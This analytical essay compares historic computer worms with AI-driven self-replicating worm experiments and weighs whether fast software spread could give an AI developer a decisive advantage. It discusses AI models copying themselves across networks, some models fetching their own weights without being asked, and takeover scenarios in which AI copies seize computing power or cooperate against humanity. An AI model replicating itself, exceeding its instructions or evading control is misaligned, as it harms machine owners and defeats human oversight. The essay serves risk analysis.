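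The fact that people launch AI-driven worms is little reason to discount them. People also wrote and released the Morris worm, Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya, and an attacker could just as easily tell an AI model to spread. David Lie, a Toronto professor who commented on the manuscript by Guan and colleagues but did not take part in the study, told Scientific American that it was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures sooner.

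### A terabyte against one packet

Other doubts concern the size of the models. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert who thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos can't feasibly copy itself at present because of the resources it would need. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, notes that weight files are very large and that some AI companies have started to guard against anyone copying them out.

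A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a one-terabyte model takes 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes, to send over a fast connection of 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second. The table assumes the same connection and one byte of storage per parameter. Developers can compress a model to about half that size or store it at twice the size.

| What the worm sends | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
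|---|---|---|
| Slammer's single packet | 404 bytes | 0.3 millionths of a second |
| Model with 27 billion parameters | 27 gigabytes | 22 seconds |
| Model with 122 billion parameters | 122 gigabytes | 1 minute 38 seconds |
| Model with 1 trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes 20 seconds |
| Model with 5 trillion parameters | 5 terabytes | 67 minutes |

The largest models today may have 5 trillion parameters or more, according to Nolan. A terabyte is about 2.5 billion times the size of Slammer's packet.

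Yet the time needed to copy a model would not by itself keep a worm from spreading within a day. If each infected machine did nothing but send a terabyte to a new machine every 13 minutes, the number of infected machines would double each time and pass 65,000 in about three and a half hours. WannaCry probably doubled more slowly, about every 24 minutes. The small models in these experiments could be copied in seconds.

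Most connections are much slower, however. Sending even the 27-gigabyte model would take three hours over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. Several copies leaving the same building would also have to share its connection, the same limit that slowed Slammer after its first minutes. A transfer this large is also hard to hide on a monitored network, whereas Slammer arrived before anyone could have seen it.

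A worm can avoid some of these transfers. In the Toronto design, machines without a GPU receive only the worm's code and use the model on another machine. Some of the models that Air and colleagues tested downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, though the researchers hadn't suggested it. This reduces the load on the infected machine's connection, but the library's operator could block the download.

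The harder limit is the processor. Slammer could run on any computer with the vulnerable database program because it needed almost no computing power. A language model needs enough memory to hold its weights and enough speed to be useful. Guan and colleagues write that GPUs of the classes they used have shipped in the millions over the past four years, so the installed base is large enough for a serious outbreak. But a worm can use only the GPUs it can reach and break into, and their owners may notice when an expensive chip is running someone else's program.

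Weaker hardware removes this limit but is much slower. If attacking one device takes 300 requests to the model and each answer is 500 tokens long, the 15 TV boxes would need about three and a half days to produce the answers at half a token per second. These numbers are illustrative, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's estimate that each copy would take a day or more.

### A week against ten minutes

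Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines in about ten minutes, while the Toronto worm copied itself to 20 machines in a week. Most of the difference in the number of machines comes from the size of the Toronto worm's test network, which had only 33.

The speeds still differ greatly on a fairer comparison. WannaCry took an average of 14 minutes to infect all 50 computers on an isolated network. The Toronto worm took about 500 times as long to reach half of a smaller network. It grew from one infected machine to 21, which is between four and five doublings, so it doubled about every day and a half on average, compared with every six to ten seconds for Slammer.

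These results don't show how fast the worm would spread on the internet. Guan and colleagues found that its growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed. At a steady three machines a day, it would need about 70 years to reach 75,000 machines. If it had kept doubling every day and a half or so, it would have reached that number in under four weeks. Neither projection is realistic. New copies attack further machines, which should make growth faster than linear on a large network, but they also compete for the GPUs that run the model.

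The gap would narrow if the model answered faster and made fewer mistakes. Guan and colleagues attribute the slow pace to the hundreds of requests needed for each target, and expect better hardware and more efficient models to speed it up. If the model ran ten times as fast and twice as many of its attempts succeeded, five days would shrink to about six hours. That would still be about 25 times slower than WannaCry in the laboratory, but too fast for an organization that takes a week to test a patch.

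Five days gives defenders time to notice the worm, disconnect machines and change passwords. None of this could have helped against Slammer, which spread in ten minutes. Patches may still come too late, because owners often need more than five days to install them.

### AI help before the release

An attacker could avoid the slow spread by using AI only to build the worm. The AI would find the flaw and write the exploit, which would shorten development. The finished worm would carry no model and need no GPUs, so it would be as small as Slammer or WannaCry and spread as fast. One patch could still stop it, but no patch would exist yet if the flaw was new.

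Halstead and Righetti studied this danger because they consider obtaining powerful exploits the main obstacle to creating destructive worms. Between July 2025 and January 2026 they surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, in rounds of 17 to 21 respondents. They asked respondents to imagine that a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work. They also asked them to assume that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards.

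The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was roughly three times the estimate for a world in which AI stopped improving. The median estimate of total expected damage from worms that year was two to five times as high as in that world, at tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti's own model, which counts only the first major worm, gave an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

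These estimates assume a capability that the respondents did not expect to exist in 2026, so they are not forecasts of that year's damage. The survey's agreement with the model is also weaker support than it seems, because the respondents read an earlier version of the study before answering. They disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable middling attackers were. The survey is reasonable evidence that informed people expect the damage to rise severalfold, but its dollar figures are rough at best.

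Most respondents thought that safeguards would reduce the risk. One option was to keep the AI on its developer's servers, where the developer could refuse dangerous requests. Another was to give defenders the unrestricted AI four months before everyone else. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough. It would be enough for widely used software that updates itself, if the defenders found the same flaws that attackers later would, but it would do little for machines that nobody maintains.

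The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed capability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both dates now look too late. When the survey took place, the best models were already good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into exploits. They became far better at writing exploits in 2026 with Claude Mythos, which none of the respondents had seen.

Halstead and Righetti did not think AI had met their full condition when they published the study, because Anthropic had not released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. They also had not examined in depth Mythos's ability to write exploits. But they found it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, with no safeguards, would meet the condition.

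## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main outbreaks, the CrowdStrike accident and one laboratory prototype. "Est." marks an estimate, and "unknown" means no reliable public figure exists. The patch column gives the time from the patch's release to the worm's release.

| Case | Development time | Age of patch | Spread time | Machines reached | Effect | Containment or recovery |
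|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | A few weeks | No patch | About 1,000 machines in 7 to 11 hours (est.) | 1,000 to 6,000 (est.) | Overloaded machines | 2 days at most sites |
| Code Red, 2001 | Unknown | 23 days | Under 14 hours | 359,000 | Network congestion | Stopped itself after 14 hours, returned in August |
| Slammer, 2003 | Unknown | 185 days | About 10 minutes (est.) | At least 75,000 | Congestion, failure of some services | First substantial filtering after 2 to 3 hours |
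| Witty, 2004 | Unknown, possibly a day | 1 day | 45 minutes | 12,000 | Destruction of data | Too late to prevent infections |
| Conficker, 2008 | Unknown | 28 days | Over 1 million machines in 6 weeks (est.) | 5 to 13 million (est.) | Spam and fraud | Author mostly cut off after 12 weeks, nearly 1 million machines still infected after almost 6 years |
| Stuxnet, 2009 | About 5 years (est.) | No patch | Unknown | One target plant, other infections not counted | Loss of about 1,000 centrifuges (est.) | Delay of weeks or months (est.) |
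| WannaCry, 2017 | At least 3 months, plus nearly a year for the exploit | 59 days | Cut short after 7 hours | 230,000 (est.) | Encryption of files | 7 hours |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months, plus the same exploit | 105 days | 7 minutes inside Maersk | 670,000 (est.) | Destruction of data | 13 days for Maersk's main systems |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | None (accident) | Not applicable | 78 minutes at most | 8.5 million (est.) | Crashes | About 10 days |
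| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 version | Unknown | Not applicable | Under 24 hours | Almost 500 packages, machines unknown | Theft of passwords and keys | New waves a year later |
| Toronto prototype, 2026 | Unknown | Up to 9 years | 5 days to half its network | 20 of 33 test machines | None (experiment) | Not tested |

NotPetya's infection total is one of the least reliable figures here. Halstead and Righetti derived it from one anonymous expert's figure of 500,000 infections in Ukraine and a separate estimate that Ukraine had 75% of all infections.

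In these cases, how fast a worm spread had little to do with how many machines it infected. Slammer was far faster than Conficker but infected far fewer machines. The age of the patch made little difference either. Six of the worms exploited flaws whose patches were 1 to 185 days old, and all six found plenty of unpatched machines.

Recovery usually took far longer than the spread. CrowdStrike's customers took about 185 times as long to recover as the faulty file took to reach them. WannaCry is the clearest case of defenders stopping a worm before it infected most of the vulnerable machines.

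### What made spread fast

A worm's growth rate depends on how many vulnerable machines it can reach, which can be a small share of the machines running the software. Weaver and colleagues note that about 10 million machines ran IIS, the web server software that Code Red attacked. The worm infected only about 360,000 of them, but these may have been nearly all the vulnerable ones reachable from the public internet.

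The Morris worm could run on only two types of computer, so it had few machines to attack. NotPetya searched only internal networks, so it depended on the M.E.Doc update and on links between offices to spread beyond them. WannaCry could spread across the internet by itself because many Windows computers exposed the vulnerable file-sharing service to anyone.

Worms also spread faster when they don't depend on people doing something. ILOVEYOU, a worm from 2000, spread through an email attachment that the recipient had to open. It infected about 50 million machines in ten days, according to a press account that Halstead and Righetti cite. If it started from one machine, it doubled about every nine hours on average, compared with every six to ten seconds for Slammer. But ILOVEYOU infected several times as many machines as Conficker, so needing a click limits a worm's speed much more than its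 reach. Shai-Hulud was limited in a similar way, since it could spread only when somebody's computer installed an infected package. CrowdStrike's update didn't have to wait for people to act, because customers had in effect agreed in advance to install whatever the company sent.

Small code helps most when a worm can send it without waiting for an answer. Slammer and Witty could do this because each fitted into a single packet. Code Red was also small, but it had to open a connection first. Weaver and colleagues estimated that it could have finished spreading in under 15 minutes instead of about 12 hours if it had searched as fast as its victims' connections allowed. The AI-driven worms are at the opposite extreme in size, with models of many gigabytes.

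Finally, a fast-spreading worm has a quick effect only if the infected computers can produce that effect themselves. Any computer can encrypt or delete its own files, but Stuxnet's makers wanted to break centrifuges, which most computers can't do. Conficker's author wanted a digital effect but had to send the infected computers instructions first, and defenders blocked most of those instructions.

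Slammer, Witty and the CrowdStrike file came closest to meeting all these conditions, and each reached its targets within 80 minutes. Witty had only 12,000 machines to find, but a head start and a high rate of attempts compensated for this.

### Development still took time

Most estimates of the work behind malicious software come from counting lines of code. Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018), in *The MalSource Dataset*, collected the source code of 456 malicious programs from 1975 to 2016. They estimated the effort with COCOMO, a model based on records of past software projects. For small, experienced teams, the formula is

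effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05

A second formula, which *MASCOT* (2025) also uses in a study of malware, converts effort into calendar time:

time in months = 2.5 × (effort in person-months)^0.38

Zeus, a program that criminals used for bank fraud, has 61,752 lines. The formulas give a development effort of 182 person-months, or about ten people working for 18 months.

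Halstead and Righetti take estimates for three worms from this study: two person-weeks for ILOVEYOU, two person-months for Sasser and eight person-months for MyDoom. Applying the formula in reverse gives about 200, 800 and 3,100 lines of code. Sasser and MyDoom both date from 2004, but Sasser spread without user action, while MyDoom arrived by email.

Halstead and Righetti also report that average effort rose from about one person-month in 2000 to about ten in 2018, although the newest programs in the collection are from 2016. The true increase may be smaller. Calleja and colleagues write that effort grew roughly tenfold per decade, but the 11% annual growth they fitted amounts to less than threefold per decade. *Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers* (2026) applied the same formula to another set of programs and found a median of only 0.4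 person-months and a maximum of about 2.5. The average therefore depends heavily on which programs researchers can obtain.

Counting lines can also be badly misleading for a single program. Cairuh, a worm from 2009, includes 22,709 lines copied from another tool in raw form. The formula would treat them as more than five years of work for one person. Slammer's 376 bytes can hold at most 376 instructions, which the formula would put at less than one person-month. That estimate leaves out the work of finding the flaw, which David Litchfield had already done. Calleja and colleagues stress that they were interested in comparisons and trends, and that the absolute values may not be accurate.

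Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and NotPetya took at least a person-year of highly skilled work, including the work on the EternalBlue exploit. They estimate that EternalBlue cost roughly $180,000 to $910,000 to develop. The estimates they collected for Stuxnet's code and exploits range from $3 million to $20 million, a small part of the whole operation's cost.

Later attackers can save time by copying earlier code. More than 2,500 lines of MyDoom's code also appear in HellBot, a program from the following year. But exploits have probably become harder to develop. EternalBlue was enough by itself to give an attacker complete control of a machine, whereas an attacker today would probably have to combine three or four exploits to do the same.

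### Fewer major worms after 2005

The best evidence that major worms have become rarer is a list of costly cyber incidents compiled by Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher at the University of Kent. Halstead and Righetti use an earlier version, which includes 17 worms. Thirteen appeared between 1999 and 2004, two in 2007–2008, and two in 2017.

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 cyber incidents of all kinds since 1998 that each affected many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. None of the four since 2023 was a worm. Costly incidents have recently become more frequent again but less severe, according to The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, so the decline is in worms, not in cyber incidents generally.

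The damage figures are of poor quality, as Johansmeyer admits. Many come from popular articles about the worst viruses in history, and these articles often repeat one another. The figures for the three most expensive incidents rely heavily on mi2g, a consultancy that critics accused of exaggerating.

Some of the figures are hard to believe. Johansmeyer puts the damage from Mimail, a 2003 email worm, at $8.9 billion, and Halstead and Righetti give about 21,000 infected machines. That would be more than $400,000 per machine, so at least one of these numbers must be badly wrong. For Melissa, a 1999 email worm, Johansmeyer rejected the FBI's estimate of $80 million as an outlier and chose $1.3 billion. If the FBI was right, Melissa does not belong on the list.

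Exaggerated damage can therefore inflate the number of incidents as well as their cost. Halstead and Righetti found no reason to think the exaggeration had changed over time. But mi2g made its estimates about twenty years ago, so they could have inflated the figures for the early years in particular.

Counting infected machines avoids this problem. By Halstead and Righetti's figures, at least six worms infected a million machines or more between 2000 and 2003. Two more did in 2007 and 2008, and none on the list has since. These counts are also rough, but they support a real decline. The early peak may have been higher, because the list leaves out Blaster, a well-known worm from 2003.

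Better email filtering probably explains much of the decline, since ten of the 13 early worms spread at least partly by email. Microsoft introduced a new filter in 2003 and reported the next year that it caught more than 90% of unwanted mail. Microsoft also began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, and automatic updates became more common soon afterwards.

Worms may also have become less attractive to criminals. Many early worm writers seem to have wanted to cause disruption or show off their skills, but later attackers were more often after money. North Korean hackers stole up to $1.5 billion from one cryptocurrency exchange in 2025. WannaCry's ransom payments came to a tiny fraction of that, and worms that make headlines also attract the police.

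Halstead and Righetti put more weight on the technical obstacles. The list can't show whether they are right, because it would look the same whether attackers were unable to build worms or preferred other crimes. However, the technical obstacles may be weakening. In a preliminary count, Halstead and Righetti found about one exploit of the most powerful class used in real attacks each year from 2020 to 2024, but about five in 2025.

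### The worms that failed

Every real worm in the table spread successfully, which is the main reason people still know about it. Johansmeyer's list is even more selective because it leaves out anything that did less than $800 million of damage. Neither the table nor the list can show how often released worms fail.

There is some evidence of worms that failed. In 2003 Weaver and colleagues referred to "already released but impotent worms" and suggested that one of them might have been a test. The first version of Code Red spread so slowly that few people would remember it if a corrected version had not followed a week later. EternalRocks lasted only a few weeks. Scalper, the worm whose code Slapper's author reused, attacked only a very small group of machines.

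The 456 programs that Calleja and colleagues collected include 58 worms, more than three times as many as are on Halstead and Righetti's list of major worms. The collection covers only about 2.4% of the families of malicious software that another study had identified. It also cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many of the 58 worms their authors released or how far each one spread.

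This selection matters less for the spread times, since one well-documented outbreak is enough to prove that a worm can reach its targets in ten minutes. The chance that a new worm would spread that fast is unknown and probably much lower than the famous cases suggest. The table probably also makes defenders look less effective than they are, because a worm they stop after a hundred infections seldom becomes famous.

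Some successful worms may also be missing because their makers had good reason to keep them secret. Flame, for example, was a spying program used in the Middle East that could spread somewhat like a worm.

### How bad 2017 could have been

WannaCry and NotPetya could have done much more damage than they did. After comparing several rough calculations, Halstead and Righetti estimate that altered versions of either worm, released in 2017, could plausibly have caused about $100 billion of damage.

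One paper's estimate for WannaCry assumes that there was no kill switch and no patch, that infections kept doubling every 1.2 hours, and that each infected machine cost about $8,700. Six hours after the real worm stopped, the hypothetical worm would have infected 8 million machines and done $66 billion of damage. After eight hours, the damage would have reached $210 billion. After 13 hours, the worm would have infected all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable machines, at a cost of $3.9 trillion. The paper treats that cost as far too high.

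The NotPetya estimate starts from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the worm cost the country 0.5% of its GDP. The same share of the world economy would be $408 billion. The claim is weak evidence, because The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* could find no method behind it, and the Ukrainian report quoted there gives the loss as "up to" 0.5%.

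Halstead and Righetti also considered the cost of replacing computers. A Ukrainian official had said that NotPetya destroyed 5% of the country's computers. If a worm destroyed 5% of the world's 2 billion computers and each cost $500 to replace, the total would be $50 billion. They give $25 billion, which appears to be an arithmetic mistake. Neither figure includes lost business.

The insurance market Lloyd's modelled a similar attack in 2019. In its scenario, a worm arrived by email and encrypted about 30 million computers in the mildest version and perhaps 73 million in the worst. Estimated losses ranged from $85 billion to $193 billion. Even in the mildest version, Lloyd's assumed that 43% of the world's devices ran the targeted system, about twice the share that WannaCry could attack.

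Halstead and Righetti doubt the highest totals because the worm would have slowed as it ran out of new machines to infect, and defenders would have had more time to disconnect and patch. Damage would also have grown more slowly than infections. A company that has to close when a tenth of its computers fail loses much less from the failure of the rest.

They describe the changes needed as modest, but some would have been much harder than others. Removing WannaCry's kill switch would have been easy, but it might not have been enough to cause $100 billion of damage, which at $8,700 per machine would require more than 11 million infected machines. Kryptos Logic's total of 14 to 16 million prevented infections is higher, but it includes repeat infections of the same machines. A flaw without a patch would have exposed far more computers, but Halstead and Righetti consider a new exploit as powerful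 as EternalBlue the hardest thing to get. NotPetya's makers could more easily have let their worm attack other networks over the internet, but by then the patch was more than three months old.

Therefore, $100 billion is a reasonable upper estimate for 2017, and it does not account for improvements in security since then. By comparison, natural disasters cost about $320 billion in 2024, according to figures Johansmeyer cites.

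## Whether fast spread could make a digital capability decisive

Some people who write about AI think that whoever first built a sufficiently capable system could gain a decisive strategic advantage with it. They disagree about the details, but if the advantage is to come from the speed of software, the argument needs five premises:

1. Copying the system costs almost nothing.
2. The machines to run the copies already exist.
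3. The builder needs nobody's permission to use those machines, or gets it quickly.
4. The copies have a large enough effect on those machines, or through them, to decide a contest.
5. Rivals cannot respond in time.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

Past worms clearly show that copying a small program can take almost no resources. They are also good evidence that the machines needed to run the copies often exist already, although Witty found only 12,000 it could infect. Neither the worms nor CrowdStrike's update had to wait for permission, because worm authors never asked for it and CrowdStrike's customers had given it in advance.

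The evidence on rivals' responses is mixed, because a victim may be unable to stop an outbreak but still recover from it. NotPetya spread through Maersk in seven minutes, too fast for anyone to stop it, but Maersk had its main systems back after 13 days and kept most of its cargo moving in the meantime. Past outbreaks provide no evidence for the premise about large effects, since no worm has ever decided a contest between countries or companies.

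### A lead of months or years

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. According to KatjaGrace's summary of his fifth chapter, the leading project in the historical cases he considers was a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. Whether such a lead is enough depends on the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts ten years, a rival six months behind goes through it almost alongside the leader, but if it lasts a month, the leader finishes before the rival starts. Progress may also accelerate during the takeoff, so even a rival that has already started may be far behind when the leader finishes.

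The speed of software matters to this argument because a leader has to turn its lead into some effect on the world, and rivals can notice, copy the idea or interfere while it does so. A project that needs two years to build factories gives them two years to respond, whereas one that can put its system to work in a day gives them almost no time.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano contributed an opposing view to the same summary. He argues that new technologies rarely let a small group dominate, because the group earns more by selling the technology than by keeping it to itself, and the rest of the world then improves it faster than the group could alone. He calculates that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. He thinks such a jump is conceivable but unlikely.

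A reader objected that the team would not have to outproduce the world if it could defeat the world's armies. Christiano replied that even a thousandfold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. But his figures depend heavily on the starting budget. By the same reckoning, a project that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase.

### How many copies

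The number of copies a leader could run also affects what it could do with a few months. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) considers what would happen if hardware became good enough for AI before software did. Sandberg explained the reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers will build a human-level AI as soon as they can afford a big enough computer. The AI will take up the whole machine, so they can add copies only as fast as they can get more hardware. If researchers instead have the hardware but lack some crucial idea, computers will keep improving while they search for it, and when they find it they can immediately run a great many copies. Sandberg calls this surplus computing power a "hardware overhang". He and Shulman conclude that human-level AI would bring gradual change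 if it came early and sudden change if it came late.

Worms exploit a similar surplus because they run on machines that other people have already bought. Modern AI has another source of spare capacity, which Sandberg's post does not discuss. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just finished training already owns or rents enough computers to run many copies.

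Holden Karnofsky estimated how many in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog. He assumed that training a human-level system would take 10^30 operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years

of work by a single copy. If the training lasted a year, the same computers could therefore run about 317 million copies at once. If it lasted three months, the computers would have to be four times as powerful, and they could run about 1.3 billion.

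Both inputs are rough. Karnofsky adapted them from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and a tenfold error in either would change the answer tenfold. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects only millions of copies on the computer clusters of about 2027, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* he also expects each copy to work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million copies at the top of that range would do as much work as 100 million people, so the two estimates differ less in total work than in the number of copies.

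These copies would run in the developer's own data centers. The developer would not have to wait for customers, or break into machines and send a huge model over slow connections as an AI-driven worm would. The premises about copying, machines and permission are therefore more likely to hold for a developer using its own computers than for any worm. But a rival with a data center of similar size could run just as many copies of its own model.

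### The company that improves its own tools

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a small group could pull ahead of everyone else. The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchange.

Hanson imagines a company, UberTool, whose tools help its staff make better tools. It keeps its improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real example he knows of is Douglas Engelbart's 1962 proposal to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. A few years later he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up.

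Hanson argues that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as vital ideas, and that the small insights usually come from a large community of builders and users. He does not think Engelbart's team missed a vital idea. Yudkowsky replies that the important difference is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. He thinks this explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Engelbart's tools made his team somewhat more productive but didn't make the engineers cleverer, whereas an AI that improved AI would be making the engineer cleverer.

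In their exchange, Yudkowsky also raises a possibility much closer to a computer worm. One AI might take over the poorly defended computing power on the internet and defend it against other AIs, which would give the first to arrive a lasting advantage. Conficker did not give its author exclusive control of the machines it infected, since some also belonged to the GameOver Zeus botnet. A more capable system might defend its machines better, but no worm so far has kept its rivals out on a large scale.

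Hanson lists leaks of information among the things that keep competitors close together. Software is especially prone to leaks because a thief who copies the file gets the whole capability. The NSA lost its exclusive use of EternalBlue this way, and WannaCry followed within a month of the public leak. A reader of KatjaGrace's summary asked why a rival with access to the leader's AI code could not simply run it. Another reader replied that the code might depend on the leader's particular computers. That dependence could delay the rival, but probably by less than inventing the system independently would. Easy copying therefore helps the leader deploy its system but also makes it harder for the leader to stay ahead.

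### Damage that does not last

The political scientist Erik Gartzke doubts that anyone could settle a conflict through the internet alone. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), he argues that most writers on cyberwar list what attackers could do without asking what the attacks would gain them. He points out that almost any driver could run over a pedestrian, but few have a reason to.

States use force either to conquer territory or to change an opponent's behavior by threatening or inflicting harm. Gartzke thinks cyberattacks do both poorly, mainly because the damage is temporary. Engineers can restore a power grid or a telephone network fairly quickly. Making concessions would not recover what the victim lost during the outage, so the loss gives it little reason to make them. The attack also reveals a weakness that the victim will then fix.

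Gartzke illustrates this with the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Japan hoped to weaken the American fleet for long enough to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia and fortify its gains. He imagines that Japan's bombs could only have disabled ships for hours, days or perhaps weeks. Japan would then have started a war with a much stronger country and gained almost nothing, unless it was ready to invade the American mainland. He concludes that a cyberattack matters strategically only if the attacker follows it with physical force, so it is most useful to countries that already have strong armed forces.

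Digital attacks are also hard to use as threats. A government that threatens to switch off an enemy's telephone network has to prove that it can, but the proof helps the enemy find and fix the vulnerability. Gartzke calls such weapons "use and lose" capabilities. He contrasts them with stealth aircraft, which stayed effective after the United States revealed them because other countries were slow to develop countermeasures.

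Gartzke's argument fits the worms well. NotPetya cost billions of dollars, but its victims recovered. Even Stuxnet, which probably destroyed equipment, delayed Iran's nuclear program by only weeks or months. He is less convincing when he calls the repairs comparatively modest, since Maersk had to rebuild thousands of machines.

Lucas Kello, whose article appeared in the same issue of *International Security*, thought comparisons with conventional war missed the real danger. As quoted in *Correspondence*, he argued that cyberweapons were widening the range of harm, between war and peace, that states could do to one another. This is compatible with much of what Gartzke says, because harm short of war can be serious and frequent without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage.

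### The Viasat attack

Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 tested Gartzke's argument under conditions that favored the hackers, because a large army was waiting to exploit whatever they achieved. About an hour before the troops crossed the border, Russian military intelligence attacked KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat, whose customers included Ukraine's army and police.

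The attackers entered through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that operators used to manage customers' modems. They then sent legitimate commands to many modems at once, overwriting important data in the modems' memory. Like CrowdStrike's faulty file, the commands went out through a channel that already reached the target machines, rather than through a worm.

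Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that hostile traffic began to disrupt the network at about 03:02 UTC. Starting at about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe went offline over about 45 minutes. The attack disconnected most of the active modems in Ukraine and many more elsewhere, tens of thousands in all. It did not damage their electronics, and a factory reset could restore them.

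Repair again took far longer than the attack. The network was largely stable within hours and fully stable within several days, but many customers needed a new modem, and Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 by 30 March. Bateman (2022) reports in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* that some modems were still offline more than two weeks after the attack.

Bateman, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that experts disagreed completely about the military value of the attack on Viasat. Dmitri Alperovitch called it "perhaps the most strategically impactful cyber operation in wartime history". James Lewis thought it had given Russia no military advantage. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first spoke of "a really huge loss in communications". He later said that Ukraine's army had used Viasat only as a backup and that its main landlines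 had kept working.

Ukrainian commanders near Kyiv lost contact with front-line soldiers in the first days, but they blamed radio jamming. Bateman considers it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the loss of Viasat made this worse. Officials had reason to play down the damage, and soldiers under fire may not have known why their equipment had stopped working. The evidence he had in December 2022 supports no firmer conclusion. The attack may have helped Russia in some early battles, but it did not win any of them by itself, and Russia failed to take Kyiv.

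Russia's other cyberattacks followed a similar course. Microsoft found that programs designed to destroy data had hit 22 Ukrainian organizations in the first week of the war. It detected about three such attacks a week over the next five weeks, and about one a week by mid-April. Russian hackers also tried to cut off electricity to between 1.5 and 2 million people in April, but defenders stopped them. In early November, after physical attacks on the power supply, 4.5 million Ukrainians had no electricity. Bateman concludes that missiles and shells did many times more damage than hacking to almost every kind of target. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* likewise predicts that cyber operations will remain "a limited tool of coercion".

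These results support Gartzke, but they do not show how much a better attacker could achieve. Bateman attributes them partly to Russia's shortage of cyber capacity, its poor military planning, and exceptional help for Ukraine from foreign companies and governments, though he adds that changing several of these factors might not have made much difference. He also cites a case in which a brief disruption was enough because it only had to last as long as an air raid. In 2007, Israel interfered with Syria's air defenses while its jets destroyed a secret nuclear site.

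### Copies that can plan

All the worms that spread widely carried crude payloads. They encrypted files, deleted them or sent traffic, and did the same thing on nearly every machine. A copied AI system could study each target, make a plan and change it when something went wrong. This is the best reason not to treat NotPetya as an upper limit.

Copies of a capable AI system could remove two of the limits that Gartzke and Bateman describe. The first is that a digital weapon is "use and lose", because the victim fixes the flaw it exploits. If an AI system could keep finding new flaws, its owner could demonstrate one and still have others in reserve, which would make threats more credible. The second is that an attacker can run short of prepared attacks, as Russia seems to have done after a few weeks. An attacker with a million skilled copies would be much less likely to run out.

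Karnofsky goes further. The copies he imagines could earn money, do research, recruit human allies and rent more computers, and they would not have to damage anything. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. The copies' main effect would come from their work, which can accumulate, whereas the damage from a worm fades as its victims repair their systems.

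But more skilled labor doesn't solve every problem. Stuxnet's makers spent heavily on human spies because some of the knowledge they needed was not on any computer. Defenders could also use AI to find flaws before attackers did and restore damaged systems faster. Extra copies of an AI would help both sides, and the history of worms doesn't show which would gain more.

Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so none could overpower the rest. He replies that this balance would not protect people if the AI systems had goals of their own and cooperated against humanity. That answer is reasonable for the scenario he has in mind, but it does not apply to a contest between two countries that both control their AI, where the weaker side would still have millions of capable copies.

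### The adoption objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the premise about permission. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and other general technologies did, because people and organizations are slow to adopt new methods. They divide the process into three stages. A review in the online law journal Jotwell illustrates these with legal research: creating a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

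*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the thesis that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". Society can therefore influence the outcome at many points after a developer has built a system. The guide argues that this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on what an AI system can do lie outside the system.

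Software development is a good test of this view because programmers adopted AI early and their work can reach users without a factory. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. The first tools, which completed lines of code, raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that worked on their own brought it to 180%.

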